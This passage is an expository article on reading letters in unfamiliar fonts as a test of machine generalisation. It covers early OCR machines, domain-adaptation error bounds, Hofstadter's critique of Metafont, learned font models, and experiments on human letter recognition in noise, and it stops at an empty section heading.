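# Reading unfamiliar fonts and other new inputs as a test of machine generalisation

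## New inputs, and what training can promise about them

Recognising letters in unfamiliar fonts is a pattern recognition problem that has also served, since the 1980s, as a test of generalisation, the ability of a person or machine to deal with cases unlike those already met. In an ordinary book font such as Times New Roman, a capital A has two slanted strokes that meet at the top and a bar between them. A decorative font may round the top, drop the bar or make the strokes out of leaves, but a person who has never seen that font will usually read its A at a glance. The two As may share few dark points when one is laid over the other, whereas an O and a Q from the same book font coincide almost everywhere. To match a human reader, a program must ignore large differences that belong to the style and respond to small ones that change the letter.

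A letterform (or glyph) is one drawn shape of a letter, and a font is a set of letterforms in one style. Printers distinguish fonts from typefaces, but "font" covers both here. A letter category contains every letterform that competent readers accept as the same letter, so the category A includes the A's of fonts that nobody has designed yet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that no fixed rule fits all of these A's.

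Most modern recognisers learn from labelled examples. The training distribution is the source of those examples, together with the probability of each kind. In a stock of office documents, for example, Arial might be common, blackletter rare and circus lettering absent. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the one that supplies the test inputs. An out-of-distribution input is a single input of a kind that the training distribution yields rarely or never. A shift can happen without any such input. If a mail sorter moves from a town where most people type their envelopes to one where half print by hand, every envelope may be of a familiar kind, with only the proportions changed. Novelty also depends on the system, since a font absent from one program's training set may make up a tenth of another's.

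### Four kinds of new input

Researchers have tested machines on "unusual text" of several kinds, and the kinds make different demands.

In the simplest case, the machine has to read a known letter in a new style. The print is clean and the image is complete, so the only difficulty is how the designer drew the shape. Testers create this situation with a held-out font, which they keep out of the training data and use only for the test.

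Blur, noise, warping and bad printing can remove or displace part of a letter's shape even when the font is familiar. Thaller (1983), in *Historical Software Issue 8*, had this problem when he tried a commercial reading machine on printed historical sources. He could not get the machine to handle n and u satisfactorily where light pressure in the press had lost the thin stroke that joins their two uprights. Unlike a change of style, such damage sets a limit for every reader, human or mechanical, because at some point the image no longer holds enough information to tell one letter from another.

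A learner may also meet an unfamiliar symbol, such as a character from a foreign alphabet, and have to pick out further instances of it. If it sees only one example first, the task is called one-shot classification. Unlike a test on a held-out font, which measures how far a learner can extend a category it already has, this task measures how quickly it can form a new one.

Finally, ordinary letters can be presented in unusual ways. Someone may print two words on top of each other, shift the upper half of a line away from the lower half, or show the letters only through slight differences in shading. The reader must find the letters before recognising them, so a failure may be due entirely to not finding them.

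A result for one kind of new input does not carry over to another without an argument. A recogniser that tolerates noise very well may have been trained on only four fonts, and a system trained on thousands of fonts may fail on text cut in half.

### Templates, features and the first reading machines

Template matching, used in the earliest reading programs, compares an image point by point with one stored shape for each letter and picks the best fit. It works well when font, size and position stay fixed. In *Modelling normal and impaired letter recognition*, Chang, Furber and Welbourne (2012) repeat the usual objection to it as an account of human reading, which is that people recognise letters whatever their size, orientation or font, and it is hard to believe that they store a template for every combination. A program can first bring each image to a standard size and position, but that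 does little about the difference between a plain A and a leafy one. Feature detection instead looks for parts such as bars, line endings and closed loops, and compares them with a list for each letter. Its best-known early form is Pandemonium, which the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge presented in 1959. In Pandemonium, many simple detectors pass their results to one unit per letter, and the most active unit determines the answer. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, who wrote with Selfridge on machine recognition, later applied the feature account to human perception. Features can still match after a change of font that makes a template fail, though someone has to choose the features. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, Eden, Shillman and Cox, in *Font-Independent Character Recognition*, looked for the properties that distinguish letters such as U and V, and extended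 earlier findings on thin handprinted characters to the thick strokes of machine print. By 1992 Mori, Suen and Yamamoto, in *Historical review of OCR research and development*, saw template matching and feature detection converging.

Commercial machines were slow to handle many fonts. In a survey for the US Navy, Gronmeyer, Ruffin and colleagues (1978), in *An Overview of Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Technology and Techniques*, described reading one machine-printed font as largely solved, and the "multifont" or "omnifont" reader as a subject of current research, along with handprint. One manufacturer expanded the store of fonts in a standard reader for the Social Security Administration so that it could read about 400. Kurzweil (1999), in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, recalls that the company he founded in 1974 to work on the problem had a program that could recognise any style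 of print by the end of that year, and that it announced a reading machine for blind people in January 1976. The office version, the Kurzweil Data Entry Machine, was "omni-font" only in the sense that it could learn any font from an operator; it could not read any font on sight. Thaller describes how the operator calibrated the machine on a few lines of a new font, then ran more lines through it and confirmed or corrected its reading of each letter, while the machine stored the results in a table for that font. Production began only after this training, for which the manufacturer allowed 10 to 30 minutes. In Thaller's own trials in May 1982, the machine identified 70% of the characters in German parliamentary records of 1848–49 about a minute after training on six lines. After an hour of training on a cleaner edition, it read a specimen without error.

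### Low test error and unfamiliar fonts

The usual way to test a recogniser is to shuffle the labelled examples, set some aside, train on the rest and count errors on those set aside. Statistical theory guarantees that if both sets come from the same distribution and the test set is large, the error rate on the test set will be close to the error rate on further inputs from that distribution. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs from a different distribution.

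Figures from the 1970s show that a good score does not guarantee that a machine can read a new font. Jacob Rabinow, an engineer at the National Bureau of Standards, told Gronmeyer and colleagues that the standard commercial error rate on machine print was one character in 100,000. Most of the machines that achieved such rates read a single font, or a few fonts one at a time.

Chang and colleagues trained a neural network with 324 input points, 50 intermediate units and 26 outputs, one per letter, on 1,033 tiny images of capital and lower-case letters. The images came from Arial, Courier New, Times New Roman and Helvetica in five sizes, plus a dot-matrix font. When they withheld a random 5% of the images from training, the network recognised 96.42% of the withheld images. One of these might be an Arial g in 10 point, with the same g in 9 and 11 point still in the training set. They then retrained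 the network on all the images and tested it on five fonts outside the set, where it scored 90.9%. The error rate rose from about 3.6% to 9.1%, and the second figure probably understates the error on unfamiliar fonts, because two of the five, Arial Unicode MS and Courier, are close relatives of fonts in the training set. If the network had read those two perfectly, its average on the other three would have been about 85%.

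Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, and those rules can give different answers on inputs outside the set. Some of the rules rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under changed conditions. Suppose that every A in the training fonts has a bar. A rule that requires the bar and one that doesn't will make the same number of errors on every test drawn from those fonts, so more tests of that kind cannot distinguish them.

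### A bound on error in a new domain

How much worse can a classifier become when the inputs change? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a much-cited answer in the form of an upper limit. Their setting has a source domain, which supplies the labelled training examples, and a target domain, where the classifier has to work. For present purposes the source is text in familiar fonts and the target is text in a new one. The theorem covers classifiers with two possible outputs, so let the question be whether a letter is an A or not. For every classifier h in the family of rules that the learner could arrive at,

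target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

The source error is the probability that h mislabels an input from the familiar fonts, and the target error is the same probability for the new font. To find λ (lambda), take the one classifier in the family whose errors on the two domains have the smallest sum; λ is that sum. It is small only if a single rule in the family can read both the old fonts and the new. The remaining quantity, d, measures how far the two domains differ in ways that matter to the family:

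d = 2 × the largest value, over all pairs h and h′ in the family, of | P(h and h′ disagree on a source input) − P(h and h′ disagree on a target input) |

Two classifiers disagree on an input when they label it differently. The probabilities of disagreement in the two domains both lie between 0 and 1, so d ranges from 0 to 2. d is 0 when every pair of classifiers disagrees equally often in both domains.

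To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier, the one that defines λ. On a target input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. The source and target errors of h* add up to λ, so the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½ d plus λ. With a source error of 0.01, a d of 0.1 and a λ of 0.02, this guarantees a target error of at most 0.08, which would be useful.

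Estimating d requires no labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues show that a divergence of this kind can be estimated by finding a classifier that tells source images from target images. If the best separator errs on 10% of each, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6; if it does no better than chance, the estimate is 0. For the d of the theorem, the separator must classify each image by whether h and h′ disagree on it. Designers make fonts to look different from one another, so a flexible family of classifiers will probably contain a good separator, which would make d large.

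The estimate also carries a charge for sampling. For m unlabelled images from each domain and a confidence of 1 − δ, the theorem adds

4 √[(2V log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m]

where V is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Take a modest family with V = 1,000, a million images from each domain and 95% confidence. With natural logarithms the charge is already about 0.68. The VC dimension of common neural networks grows faster than the number of their weights, which pushes the charge far above 1.

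#### Two classifiers and a font without bars

The broad rule (bar optional) and the narrow rule (bar required) both label every source input correctly, because every A in the familiar fonts has a bar and no other letter fits either rule. The two rules therefore disagree on no source input. If the target consists of A's in a new font that draws the letter without a bar, the broad rule accepts all of them and the narrow rule rejects all of them, so the two disagree on every target input. Then d = 2 × |0 − 1| = 2 and ½ d = 1. The bound puts the target error at no more than 1, which is true of any classifier. Such a bound is called vacuous.

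A pair of rules gives d = 2 only if the two disagree on every test input. If the test contains all 26 capitals equally often and the rules differ only on the A's, the pair contributes 1/26, or about 0.04, to ½ d. But d is determined by the worst pair in the family. If the family is rich enough to recognise the new font, then for most rules it also contains another rule that gives the same output on the old fonts and the opposite output on the new one, and that pair brings d back to 2.

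The broad rule makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0. Both rules have a source error of 0, so the training data give no basis for choosing between them. For the narrow rule, the bound is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which is exactly its error on the new font. Because the theorem must hold for every classifier in the family, it cannot guarantee a lower error for the broad rule.

A learner that does arrive at the broad rule must get there through inductive bias or wider training data. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well, such as the design of the network, a tendency in training to find simple rules before complicated ones, or a built-in theory of strokes. As for wider data, if the makers add enough fonts, some will have A's without bars, and the narrow rule will start to make mistakes in training.

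The bound can reflect inductive bias only partly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that d depends on the family of classifiers, so the same two domains can yield very different values. Excluding the narrow rule and similar rules from the family lowers d, but leaving them in and relying on a training procedure that seldom selects them changes the outcome without changing d. Wider data can also help more than the bound shows. Suppose that one training image in five is now a barless A of the new kind. The narrow rule has a source error of 0.2 and any competent learner will discard it, yet ½ d is still 0.8, because the narrow and broad rules disagree on a fifth of the source and all of the target. The broad rule never errs, but the bound still allows it an 80% error rate on the target. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) attributes the looseness of the bound to searching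 over both classifiers in a pair, and describes a later measure that gives a tighter bound.

#### Whether later bounds do better

Later bounds have not removed the difficulty for new fonts. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25 published bounds for learning without target labels and find that none was computed in full in the paper that published it. They judge the 2010 bound intractable for neural networks, because nobody can search every pair of networks in so rich a family and an incomplete search gives a d too low to guarantee anything. λ is also a problem because it depends on the missing target labels.

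Breitholtz and Johansson also computed four other bounds on two tasks they had deliberately made easy. In one, a network sorted digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The source and target data both mixed plain handwritten digits with digits blended into patches of photographs, but in different proportions. All four bounds came out above 1. These bounds grow looser the further training moves the network's weights from a starting distribution. When they used part of the training data to choose a better starting distribution, some of the bounds fell below 1. The tightest of the bounds that need no target labels gives more weight to source examples of a kind that is more common in the target.

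The success depends on every target input being one that could also have appeared in the source. A letterform in a truly new font does not meet this condition. One of the four bounds accounts for such inputs with a term that multiplies the share of target inputs outside the source's range by the worst error any classifier in the family makes on them. With a wholly new font, that share is 1 and the guarantee is lost again.

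None of this predicts that a given recogniser will fail. An upper limit of 1 on the error rate still allows perfect performance, and the network of Chang and colleagues correctly read nine letters in ten from fonts that no useful guarantee covered. The theory does establish that performance on new letterforms has to be measured by experiment, and that a good result has to be explained by the learner's bias or the breadth of its data.

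### Requirements of a sound test

The tester first needs evidence that the input is new to the system. A new name is not enough, because fonts with different names can look much alike, as Courier and Courier New do. For a small network, the tester can list the training fonts and measure how close each test letterform is to its nearest neighbour in the training set. For the Kurzweil machine, the tester would have to ask what the operator had already taught it. For systems trained on a large part of the web, the risk is train-test overlap, where the training data already contained the test items or close matches. A tester who cannot inspect the data can commission a font after training has ended, though even a new design may resemble an old one.

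A score also needs a human baseline under the same conditions. An accuracy of 90% is poor if people score 100%, but remarkable if they score 70%. The conditions include the size of the image, the time allowed, any blur or noise, and what the reader knows beforehand. Chang and colleagues took some care to match conditions when they compared their network's confusions with those of people. In the human experiments, the letters were so degraded that people named only about half of them correctly, so the researchers added noise to the images until the network also scored 50%. The people knew whether to expect capitals or lower case, and the network received the same information through an extra input. Context matters as much. Gronmeyer and colleagues mention an IBM mail reader in New York that checked each address against a table of acceptable streets and could choose the destination even when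 some characters were unreadable. Its success on addresses doesn't measure how well it read individual characters, and a fair comparison would give human readers the same table or remove it from the machine.

Testers need to state the scoring rule in advance, including how it treats refusals and what unit it counts, because the same performance can yield very different numbers. The Kurzweil machine computed a probability for each identification and passed doubtful characters to the operator. The user could move the threshold, and a stricter setting would probably lower the error rate but increase the manual work. The 400-font reader at the Social Security Administration accepted 68% of lines, with a substitution rate of 4%. If a line holds 30 characters and each has the same independent chance of acceptance, an acceptance rate of 68% for lines corresponds to about 98.7% for characters. Many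 studies of whole passages use the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added characters divided by the number of characters in the true text. Even then, the tester has to decide whether a capital O in place of a zero counts as an error, since the two have the same shape in some fonts.

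## The argument that no fixed rule fits every letter A

If a written rule could define a letter category, a program could apply it to new fonts without special difficulty. In 1982, Hofstadter began arguing that no such rule exists, in reply to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written a program for drawing letters.

### Metafont and the blending of fonts

Knuth wanted to control the look of his books down to the shapes of the letters. In his program, Metafont, a designer describes each letter as a drawing procedure with adjustable parameters, such as the height of a crossbar or the width of the serifs (the small strokes at the ends of longer ones). Because letters share parameters, one change alters the whole alphabet consistently, and one description yields a large family of fonts. Knuth demonstrated this by printing Psalm 23 with 28 parameters that shift slowly from character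 to character. The psalm starts in a compact, old-fashioned font with serifs and ends in a wide, modern one without them.

In *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, Hofstadter (1982) praised the program but objected to one sentence in the article that introduced it. Knuth had asked whether anybody really needs a font "one fourth of the way between Baskerville and Helvetica", which presupposes that Metafont could produce one. Knuth made the fonts at the two ends of Psalm 23 by fitting his parameters to one font, Monotype Modern Extended 8A, and then pushing the settings far from that model. He had not joined two existing fonts, so the psalm does not prove that Metafont could do so, though it may seem to.

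To blend two existing fonts, a designer must find a set of features for each letter that both versions share and that describes both completely. Every setting of those features between the two versions must also produce a valid letter. Hofstadter thought that a patient and ingenious person might manage this for Baskerville and Helvetica. The round dot on the Baskerville i would have to become square, and the tail of the Q would have to shrink to a stub. He set the lower-case g aside because the two fonts construct it in different ways. For other pairs, he challenged readers even to imagine the result. One of his examples was a font halfway between Magnificat, whose letters have long curling tendrils, and the heavy, pared-down Stop.

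Hofstadter then reasoned that if a program can blend any two fonts on demand, any two fonts must share the same parameters, and therefore all fonts must share one set. For the letter A, that would amount to a "universal A-machine", in which every combination of settings gives an A and every possible A corresponds to some combination. This step is weaker than the rest of the paper, because a program could do everything Knuth's sentence implies by working out a new set of shared parameters for each pair of fonts. Hofstadter also doubted that Knuth believed in such a machine, so his remaining arguments are best read as aimed at the idea rather than at Knuth.

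### Every A, and only A's

The universal machine would have to be complete, meaning that it can produce every A, and consistent, meaning that it never produces anything else. A machine can draw infinitely many A's without being complete, as one with a single parameter does when the parameter slides from one end of its range to the other.

Each condition is easy to meet without the other. A program that draws one Helvetica A and stops is consistent. Printing every possible pattern of black and white dots, on grids of every size, would make a program complete, because every A would eventually appear. A 20 by 20 grid alone has 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, including other letters and pictures of animals and people. The hard part is writing a screening program that keeps the A's and discards everything else.

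Hofstadter compared this difficulty with the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. For any such system strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, so G is true. This means that no consistent system of this kind can prove every truth of arithmetic. Adding G to the axioms gives a stronger system, but the same construction yields a new sentence that the stronger system cannot prove.

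Logicians call a set with this property productive. More exactly, a set is productive if there is a mechanical procedure that takes any program listing only members of the set and returns a member that the program never lists. Hofstadter proposed that the categories of A's, chairs and waltzes behave in the same way, so that better and better machines can cover more of each category but never all of it. He called this "not a mathematically provable fact but a metaphor". The logicians Emil Post and John Myhill had used the comparison before him.

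Gödel's construction is a mechanical procedure that turns a description of any system of arithmetic into a truth that the system cannot prove. The comparison with letters fails because nobody has a similar procedure that turns the code of an A-drawing program into an A that the program cannot draw. Type designers can often supply such an A, but they do it by ingenuity. Their record supports the prediction that somebody will always think of another A, but it doesn't prove it.

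Taken literally, the claim also fails for images of any fixed size. A productive set must be infinite, but only finitely many patterns fit on a 20 by 20 grid. If readers had settled views on all of them, a list of the accepted patterns would be a complete and consistent rule. Nobody could compile or store that list, so the useful question is whether any person or training procedure could find a much shorter rule that works nearly as well. Gödel's theorem has no bearing on whether such a rule exists or can be found.

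Another possible objection to the comparison is that mathematical truth is fixed, while the edge of the category A is a matter of opinion. Hofstadter replied that mathematicians also disagree over some statements that the standard systems cannot settle, such as the axiom of choice. That may answer the objection, but where readers disagree about whether a shape is an A, there is no correct answer for a machine to match in a test.

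### Shatter and Stop

The paper is persuasive mostly because of its examples of particular fonts. Shatter looks like Helvetica Medium Italic cut into displaced pieces. A designer who has seen Shatter could add a "shatter" parameter to a Metafont version of Helvetica, but one who had studied only Helvetica, however carefully, would have had no reason to include it. Hofstadter compares this to a scientist who gives thanks for "my first Nobel Prize". Until somebody wins a second prize, nobody thinks of the number of prizes a winner has as something that could vary.

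He connected this with the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the difficulty of specifying in advance which of countless factors will matter. A person who promises to be at the station at seven may sensibly add "unless there's a traffic jam" but not "unless a volcano buries my car". No one can give a general rule for which exceptions make sense. Similarly, no designer can list in advance all the ways Helvetica might vary. By 1982 designers had already produced Helvetica Rounded, Helvetica Rounded Deco and Helvetican Flair, and each needed parameters that a plain description of Helvetica would lack.

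Another approach is to replace the parameters with one geometric property that all A's share. People had suggested to Hofstadter that an A is always closed at the top and open at the bottom. He printed 56 capital A's from a lettering catalogue, and the one in the typeface Stop seems to break both conditions. Many others break at least one, and in several it is hard to decide what counts as the top or an opening.

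Any fixed questionnaire about the parts of an A has the same problem. A question about the width of the crossbar has no answer if the letter has no crossbar, and too many answers if it has three. In some fonts two strokes together serve as one part, or one stroke serves as two. Hofstadter compares this to a Londoner who arrives in New York and asks for the Houses of Parliament. London is both the capital of its country and the main commercial city, but in the United States those are two different cities.

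The typeface Stop disproves one rule and the 56 A's disprove several others, but they cannot show that every rule fails. A simple rule may do well on a narrower range of fonts. Zender (2026) recalls one such attempt in *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve*, the editorial that introduced the reprint of Hofstadter's paper in *Visible Language*. In 1979 the type designer Adrian Frutiger laid the most widely used typefaces over one another and found that they overlapped in what he called a basic skeleton for each letter. This works for fonts meant for reading at length, which have to resemble each other. Hofstadter chose display fonts because they are vivid, but he maintained that the same problems reappear in conservative fonts when one looks closely enough.

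### Roles in place of shapes

Hofstadter proposed that A's share a set of roles, which he defined as conceptual parts that quite different shapes can fill. The role "crossbar", for example, has a set of tests rather than a list of parameters, and a candidate stroke gets a score based on how many tests it passes and how well. A stroke that scores above one threshold fills the role comfortably. Below that threshold it fills the role badly, and below a second, lower threshold it does not fill the role at all.

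Suppose there are four tests for a crossbar: the stroke is roughly level, roughly straight, near mid-height, and joined to its neighbours at both ends. A stroke must pass at least two tests to qualify, and three passes make it a comfortable fit. A wavy bar that passes the other three tests fits comfortably, while a steeply sloping bar that stops short on one side passes only two and barely qualifies. An A without any bar leaves the crossbar role empty, but a reader may still identify it because the two slanting sides fill their own roles and no other capital fits the whole shape better.

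Different letters can share a role, such as the crossbar in A, e, f and t. If a font fills that role in a peculiar way in one letter, the peculiarity can guide a reader or designer in the others. Hofstadter called the record of such a peculiarity a "quirk-note". In the font Airkraft, for example, two strokes form the crossbar of the A, and in Arnold Böcklin the crossbar has an unusual slant. In a letter without a crossbar, another part may have the same trait. The diagonal of an N can correspond to the crossbar of an A in one font but not in another, so no fixed table of correspondences will work.

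What counts as one letter also depends on the other letters. An upright with a bowl beside it strongly suggests a b, but other combinations suggest two letters at once, and the reader must choose one. In Hofstadter's account, part of knowing what an h can look like is knowing how far its shape can change before it becomes a k. The boundary between T and t is especially narrow, because a T becomes a t as soon as the upright extends above the bar. A description of A alone would therefore leave out part of what makes a shape an A.

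The idea had a precedent in the "functional attributes" that Barry Blesser described in 1973 with several colleagues, including the MIT researchers Eden, Shillman and Cox. It suits recognition better than drawing because strokes that look different can all make good crossbars, whereas a Metafont setting determines a letterform exactly.

One may object that a program that works with roles is still a fixed rule, because somebody has to write its tests and thresholds, such as the test for "roughly level". Hofstadter and McGraw (1993), in *Letter Spirit*, a report on a planned letter-designing program of that name, concede that roles have blurred edges just as whole letters do, but argue that it is easier to say what belongs to a role than what belongs to a letter. That is plausible for a crossbar but less obvious for a letter like x. Most Americans think of x as two crossing slashes, but according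 to McGraw and Hofstadter (1993), in *Letter Spirit*, a shorter account of the same project, English children learn to write it as two small crescents back to back. The printed shape can be identical, so a program that works with roles must also be able to choose how to divide a letter.

Two stronger remarks are attributed to Hofstadter: that the central problem of artificial intelligence is the letter "a", and that handling letterforms as people do would take full-scale artificial intelligence. Neither is in the 1982 paper. The most likely place to find them is *Metamagical Themas*, his 1985 collection, which McGraw and Hofstadter recommend for background. McGraw and Hofstadter come close to the first remark when they ask, "What is the conceptual essence of the letter 'a'?", but they present this more modestly, as one specific form of a broader question about what makes human concepts flexible.

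### What follows for a recogniser

A perfect recogniser, which only has to label the shapes it meets, would be enough to build Hofstadter's universal machine, which has to generate all A's and only A's. The machine could run through every dot pattern and keep those the recogniser accepts. The screening program in his dot-pattern example is a recogniser of this kind. So if the set of A's were productive, a perfect recogniser could not exist either.

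A recogniser can be useful without being perfect, however. It has to be right about nearly all the letters that people print and can read, but it may be wrong about any number of A's that no one will ever draw. The argument does not establish a minimum number of errors. A machine could misjudge a vast range of possible A's and still match human readers on every catalogued font.

The argument applies to people as well as machines. Hofstadter claimed that no finite entity, "inanimate mechanism or animate organism", can produce all A's and only A's. People are finite, so by his reasoning they have no recipe for the letter A. They have the category anyway, so lacking the recipe does not mean lacking the category. The paper therefore gives no reason to expect people and machines to differ in how well they read unfamiliar fonts, and a tester who finds a difference would need another explanation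 for it.

In the broadest sense, the argument applies to neural networks too, since a trained network is a fixed rule with a finite number of parameters. But the case against Metafont depends on what the parameters stand for. Each one measures, in Hofstadter's words, "some specifically geometric feature of a letter", which a designer had to notice and choose. The objection to fixed questionnaires therefore doesn't apply to the network of Chang and colleagues, because training adjusted its connection strengths and no person had to decide whether crossbars would matter. *Metamagical Themas, 40 Years Later* (2022), a blog post, treats the critique of Knuth as an example of what Hofstadter failed to foresee, since he wrote before statistical methods and deep learning displaced attempts to build intelligence from symbolic rules. That seems a fair comment on how far his argument reaches, but it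 doesn't answer his criticism of hand-chosen parameters.

Shatter poses a similar problem for a trained network. A network trained only on intact letters has no more information about sliced ones than the designer who had studied only Helvetica. The designer failed to foresee sliced letters, while the network's training data lacks them. Whether the network can read Shatter anyway depends on its inductive bias, as with the barless A.

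### Learned font models and the challenge to Knuth

Networks that draw letters come closer to the question debated in 1982. In 2014 Neill Campbell and Jan Kautz built a model that learned a continuous map of existing fonts, on which a user could pick a spot between two of them. In *A Learned Representation for Scalable Vector Graphics*, Lopes, Ha and colleagues (2019) point out that the main weakness of learning from matched points along letter outlines is that all examples of a character must consist of equivalent shapes. Hofstadter had predicted this restriction, since an *a* with a hook over its bowl and an *a* without one have no complete set of matching points.

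Hofstadter wrote that no general recipe exists for interpolating between shapes, because somebody must specify which point in one corresponds to which point in the other. Lopes and colleagues later built a system that blends letterforms without anyone specifying these correspondences. They trained it on 14 million characters from roughly 220,000 fonts. One part of the system turns the image of a character into 32 numbers that describe its style. Another part takes those numbers and a label such as "A" or "2", and produces a series of commands for drawing lines and curves. To blend two letterforms, the system moves in a straight line from one set of 32 numbers to the other and draws the character at points along the way. The results change smoothly, even though neighbouring drawings can use different numbers of commands.

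The system can also extend a style from as little as one letter to a whole alphabet, as he expected of a true letter-designing program. The researchers computed the 32 numbers from a single character and had the system draw the other 61. Using five characters instead of one made the style more consistent in most of the 19 fonts they examined.

This is still some way from a universal A-machine. The system receives the letter as a separate label, so it does not have to work out what an A is from the style numbers. The researchers chose each published drawing as the best of ten attempts, so not every setting is guaranteed to give a valid letter. They also kept only characters that take fewer than 50 drawing commands, which probably excludes the more tangled letters of Magnificat. And the 32 numbers summarise fonts that already existed, which makes them parameters after the fact, on a very large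 scale. The work does show that a single set of parameters can cover far more ordinary fonts than Hofstadter's examples suggest, as long as the parameters do not each need a name.

A variable font is a single font file with sliders for properties such as weight and width, much like a Metafont family. More recently, Benedek, Shamir and Fried (2026), in *NIV*, trained a network to turn an ordinary font into a variable one. The network only predicts how far each point on a letter's outline should move when a slider moves. They used variable fonts from Google's public collection, where professional designers had already specified the movements, and held whole fonts back for testing. On those fonts the network's typical error was about 2.6% of the em, the square within which a designer draws each letter, compared with 7.2% if every point had stayed where it was. When they held back characters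 instead of fonts, the error was 2.7%.

The sliders control weight, width, slant and optical size (adjustments for printing large or small). They automate making variations on a single font, which Hofstadter considered the manageable task. They do not blend two given fonts. Because they only move existing points, they also offer no obvious way to divide one crossbar into three, and none of them breaks letters into pieces.

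Benedek and colleagues suggest that the lower error on new fonts arises because a new style has to keep some structural regularities of existing styles for people to read it. If so, legibility restricts what designers can invent, and a recogniser has less novelty to handle than Hofstadter's endless supply of A's implies. This explanation fits text fonts best. The researchers also tried their network on a font made from one person's handwriting, but they judged the result by eye and gave no error figure.

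Someone could still give a learned model Hofstadter's challenge by asking it for the font halfway between Magnificat and Stop and showing the result to readers. The readers could judge whether each letter was legible, but it would be harder to establish whether the font was halfway between the two because, as Hofstadter observed, there is no objective measure of consistency of style.

### Zender's reading of the paper

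Zender reads the paper as being about machines in general. According to him, Hofstadter makes clear that "machines are limited by being… machines", and so explained in 1982 something important about present-day AI. As support, Zender quotes Hofstadter's sentence that some possibilities will be left out however many new knobs one adds. In the paper, that sentence is about a Metafont program for Helvetica. Hofstadter's broader claim about finite entities applies to people too, so it cannot distinguish them from machines.

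Hofstadter also considered whether the spirit behind a letter might defy the computational approach, and answered, "Not at all, in my opinion." He wrote that a program that designs typefaces was "not an impossibility". He expected it to make mistakes, and to have a taste of its own that would surprise the people who wrote it. But Hofstadter and McGraw report that they had first hoped to design typefaces as complex as Helvetica, found it too difficult, and changed to letters made of short straight lines on a small grid.

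Zender's own suggestions are closer to Hofstadter's position than his summary of that position is. He thinks Knuth bypassed the question of what an A is by starting from a pen stroke, and that the answer may lie in how basic visual features interact. He allows that someone might build an AI typeface generator on that basis, though he wonders why anyone would want to.

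## Experiments on people reading unfamiliar letters

Hofstadter assumed that people can read the fonts in his examples. Psychologists have measured how well people recognise letters, but rarely with clear print, because practised readers make too few errors on it to measure. Instead, they show letters that are faint or incomplete, or show them only briefly, and find the point at which people begin to fail.

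### Letters in visual noise

The broadest measurements come from a 2006 study by Denis Pelli, a vision scientist at New York University, with Burns, Farell and Moore-Page. The observers were aged 3 to 68. Some had never seen the alphabets they were tested on, and others read them fluently. *Feature detection in object recognition* (Pelli, 2007) lists the materials, which include English letters in Bookman, Courier, Helvetica and the ornate script Künstler, and characters from Arabic, Armenian, Chinese, Devanagari and Hebrew. The study also used invented alphabets called Checkers, made of squares filled in on a small grid.

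In each trial of *Grouping in object recognition*, a later study with the same kind of task, a faint letter overlaid with random light and dark specks appears for a fifth of a second. After another fifth of a second, the whole alphabet appears in the same font, and the person clicks on the letter they think they saw. The experimenters vary the contrast, which is how far the letter's brightness differs from the background's, to find a threshold. This is the lowest contrast at which the person reaches a fixed score, such as 75% correct.

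A threshold is hard to interpret by itself, because some alphabets contain many similar letters and would be difficult for any reader. Researchers therefore run an ideal observer on the same task. This is a program that knows the exact shape of every letter in the font and the statistics of the noise, and always picks the most probable letter. With font, size and position all fixed, template matching, which coped so badly with new fonts in the earliest reading machines, is the best possible method. Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli (2013), in *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, define a person's efficiency as

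efficiency = threshold energy of the ideal observer / threshold energy of the person

The energy of a letter is proportional to the square of its contrast. If a person needs a contrast of 0.30 to reach the score the ideal observer reaches at 0.10, the person needs nine times the energy, and their efficiency is (0.10 / 0.30)² = 0.11, or 11%.

Measured efficiencies are close to the value in the example above. Sanocki and Dyson (2011), in *Letter processing and font information during reading*, quote efficiencies from the 2006 study of 9% for Bookman, 14% for Helvetica and 15.5% for Bookman Bold. The Checkers alphabet on a 2 by 3 grid, which isn't used for books, reached 30.8%. Sanocki and Dyson doubt that the measure can be applied to reading, because good text fonts score so low on it. Part of the answer is that efficiency doesn't measure legibility. If the ideal observer needed a contrast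 of 0.20 in some font and a person needed 0.40, efficiency would be 25%, yet the person would find that font harder to see than the one in the example above.

Efficiency varied between fonts mainly with the shapes of the letters. Pelli's team measured each letter's perimetric complexity, which is the square of the length of its outline, including inner edges, divided by its ink area. *Perimetric Complexity of Binary Digital Images* (Watson, 2012) also divides by 4π, so that a disc, the simplest shape, has a complexity of 1. A square then has a complexity of 1.27, and a square with a square hole half its width has 3.82. Enlarging a shape doesn't change its complexity. A thin stroke of length L and thickness t has an outline of about 2L and an ink area of L × t, so its complexity before Watson's division is about (2L)² / (L × t) = 4L / t. Long, thin strokes therefore have high complexity, and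 the curling strokes of Magnificat presumably have very high complexity.

Across all the fonts and alphabets, efficiency was inversely proportional to complexity and nearly independent of everything else, including the observer's age and years of reading. By this rule, strokes 1.7 times as thick should raise efficiency about 1.7 times, roughly the step from Bookman to Bookman Bold. If the number of features in a letter grows with its complexity, as Dubois and colleagues assume, their figures imply that a person needs about 1.9 times the energy to identify a letter with twice as many features. Ornament therefore raises the energy a person needs, but not the energy needed by the ideal observer, a perfect template matcher that already knows the font.

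### Learning a new alphabet

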